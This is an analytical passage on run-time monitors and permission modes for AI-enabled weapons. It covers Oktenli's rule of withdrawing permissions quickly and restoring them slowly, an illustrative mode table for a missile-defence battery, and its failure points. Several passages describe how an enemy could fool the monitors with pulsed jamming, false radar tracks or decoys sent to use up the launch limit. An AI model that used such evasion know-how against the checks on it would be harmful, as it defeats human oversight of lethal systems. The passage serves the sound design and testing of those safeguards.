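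Run-time assurance works well in these tests partly because altitude and g-forces are easy to measure, but no simple instrument shows whether a radar track is hostile. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the method to perception, the software that interprets sensor data. It warns that redundant AI components often share the same faults, a problem that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor would reduce. A weapon's monitor should rely on physical facts where it can. For example, if an object is moving at three times the speed of sound, the monitor can rule out an airliner regardless of the AI's label.

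The monitor can also break or come under attack. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the component that decides when to switch both run correctly. Even a monitor that runs correctly needs accurate inputs. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, according to AFRL, and an enemy can jam GPS.

### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

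In June 2026 Burak Oktenli proposed a check outside the AI with four outcomes: act, hand the decision to a person, hold, or abort. The system would shift decisions toward a person whenever its inputs became less trustworthy. His second Modern War Institute article, in August, covered how the system regains a permission it has lost, and his rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

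He describes a loitering munition that loses its datalink and satellite navigation and correctly stops itself from attacking. If the software restores full permission as soon as one clean position update arrives or the link briefly returns, an enemy can choose when the weapon is free to fire by pausing the jamming. The enemy might do so when only decoys or the weapon's own side are in view. Short bursts of jamming can also require fewer resources than constant jamming and be harder to locate.

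If the evidence hovers around a threshold, permission can switch on and off repeatedly, even if no enemy is trying to make that happen. Aircraft engineers solved a similar problem by latching the backup system, so that it stays in control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

A simple release condition is a run of good readings. Suppose a system takes one reading per second, and each has an independent chance *p* of being good. The average wait for *n* good readings in a row is (1 − *p*^*n*) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*^*n*) seconds.

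| Good readings required in a row | Average wait under jamming (half are good) | Average wait in good conditions (99% are good) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| 3 | 14 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 34 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 20 | 24 days | 22 seconds |

Requiring ten good readings delays permission by about ten seconds when conditions really have improved, and it prevents almost all random gaps in the jamming from restoring permission. But an enemy can still restore permission by switching off the jammer for ten seconds. Oktenli therefore suggests that some missions should also require agreement from an independent source or fresh input from an operator.

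He would tie the restored permission to the evidence behind it, so that it lapses if the target track, the navigation data or the model version changes before the weapon fires. Testers should also attack the recovery rule, for instance with pulsed jamming, and not only try to fool the software that recognizes targets.

One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam constantly to stay safe. Oktenli replies that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. It could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a designated area. This keeps the weapon useful, but jamming may still protect the enemy from attack, which is easier to accept for a loitering munition than for a battery defending a city. Oktenli reports no trials, though latching is well established in aircraft.

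### An illustrative design for a mass missile attack

The following design and its numbers are illustrative. A battery defends a city against ballistic missiles, and an AI system sorts the radar tracks and assigns interceptors. Three operators can each judge one engagement every 15 seconds, or 12 a minute in total. If 60 missiles arrive over two minutes, the operators can approve only 24 engagements, leaving 36 missiles unopposed. The battery therefore needs a mode in which the AI can launch interceptors without approval for each one, although that mode would be dangerous on an ordinary day.

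| | Watch | Supervised | Mass attack | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None (normal mode) | Warning of a possible attack | At least 12 incoming tracks in a minute, each confirmed by two separate radars | A radar fails, or the two disagree |
| Authorizer | Standing orders | Battery commander | Regional commander, who arms the mode beforehand | None needed; the monitor switches |
| Capability unlocked | Track and recommend | Launch after an operator approves each engagement | Launch without approval at tracks above 1,000 meters per second that are heading for the city | New tracks need an operator's approval; those already confirmed keep their status |
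| Compensating control | Launchers locked | Direct line to air traffic control | Airspace closed to civilian flights; at most 80 launches | No entry into mass attack mode |
| Time limit | None | 24 hours | Armed for 12 hours; active for 10 minutes | Until the evidence recovers |
| Record | Changes of setting | Each approval and how long it took | Each launch and the evidence for it, sent outside the unit | Which input failed, and when |
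| Conditions for return | Not applicable | Warning lifted or time expired | No confirmed track for two minutes, or a limit reached; two people then check the settings | The radars agree for 60 seconds and an operator confirms |

Mass attack mode allows automatic fire only when a commander has armed it and radar tracks show a mass attack, so neither a frightened commander nor false tracks can start it alone. The monitor reads the radars directly instead of relying on the AI's summary. When the mode ends, the battery returns to supervised fire rather than shutting down.

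The recovery rule needs an exception for mass attacks. Suppose one radar fails during the attack and then recovers. If 30 missiles arrive each minute and the operators can approve only 12, a 60-second wait would leave 18 that nobody had time to judge. When a mass attack is already under way, the rule could require only five seconds of agreement and no confirmation, which would leave only one or two unjudged. An enemy could exploit the shorter wait more easily, but the tracks would still have to pass the speed and direction checks. Oktenli also expects a short-range defense under mass attack to need a different recovery rule from a munition flying near civilians.

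Planners should settle such a table before they buy the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, observes that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. A monitor with its own connection to the radars, for example, would be hard to add later.

### Where the design could fail

An enemy could fake the emergency by feeding false tracks to the radars. The commander's decision and the second radar make this harder, and the closed airspace and the speed check mean that a successful fake would mostly waste interceptors instead of killing airline passengers. Friendly military aircraft would still be at risk, because an interceptor fired at a false track can hit a real plane, as one did in 2003. The design also has no good defense against cheap decoys that fly as fast as missiles. Both radars will confirm the decoys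 because they are real objects, and an enemy who knows about the 80-launch limit can send 80 of them before its missiles.

The table also has no mode for a crisis that nobody planned for. If 200 slow drones attack instead of missiles, none will pass the speed check, and the battery will stay in supervised mode at 12 engagements a minute. The crew can at least keep fighting in that mode without breaking a safeguard. A new mode would take time, although perhaps less than it used to. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes developing and testing updates to the X-62A's AI within hours. Lawyers would have to review changes just as quickly, but the Lieber Institute thinks the Army's centralized legal reviews can't match the pace of innovation in the field. Letting the commander adjust the speed limit would be faster, but it would bring back the freely adjustable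 settings that the modes replaced.

A commander might also renew the mode until it became permanent, much as the Army kept Patriot's automatic mode after 1991. Mass attack mode is armed for 12 hours at a time, so a year of continuous arming takes 730 renewals, and nobody will think hard about the later ones. The authority to renew could therefore pass to the defense minister after a week and, after a month, to a panel that must first see new test results. The closed airspace also helps, because airlines and passengers would object every day. These measures don't settle what to do in a long war, when the threat may really last for years and a permanent mode may be right. Also, a minister who fears blame for a successful attack will probably keep renewing the mode.

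Real mass attacks are rare, so the AI will have learned mostly from simulations and may behave differently in a real one. When AI first flew the X-62A, DARPA (2023) found no major issues but some differences from simulation. Live flights help, but even if all 27 X-62A intercepts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The monitor helps most here, because its limits hold whatever the AI does. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) found that run-time checks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even when their neural-network controllers gave unsafe commands. The battery's monitor could also catch a failure to launch. If a confirmed missile still had no interceptor assigned a few seconds before the last chance to stop it, a simple backup rule would assign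 one. But the monitor would miss poor choices that stay within the limits, such as firing three interceptors at one missile early in the attack and running out before the end.

### Whether an approved mode invites use

A commander will find it easier to order a crisis mode once it has a name, a procedure and a legal review. Critics can point to the Patriot missile system, whose automatic mode began as an exception. Supporters reply that without an approved mode people improvise, as the officers at Malmstrom apparently did in 1962, and that an improvised change has no tests, time limit or record.

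An approved crisis mode can make each use safer but also lead crews to loosen the safeguard more often, so its net effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose, for illustration, that in ten serious crises, crews without an approved mode would improvise four times, with a 5 percent chance of a grave accident each time. The expected number of accidents is 0.2. With an approved mode, they loosen the safeguard eight times, but the risk per use is only 1 percent, so the expected number falls to 0.08. If they also use the mode in 20 lesser alerts in which nobody would have improvised, the total rises to 0.28, which is worse than having no mode. A strict trigger therefore matters more than making the mode hard to use in a real attack.

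The argument about improvisation also assumes that people can improvise. An artillery crew can usually find a way around a software limit on its own equipment, so refusing to plan for the crisis may only hide the workaround. But a unit without the decryption key to a cyberattack module can't produce one under pressure. Leaving out the crisis mode does prevent the use of a capability locked that firmly, so a government that never wants it used should leave the mode out.
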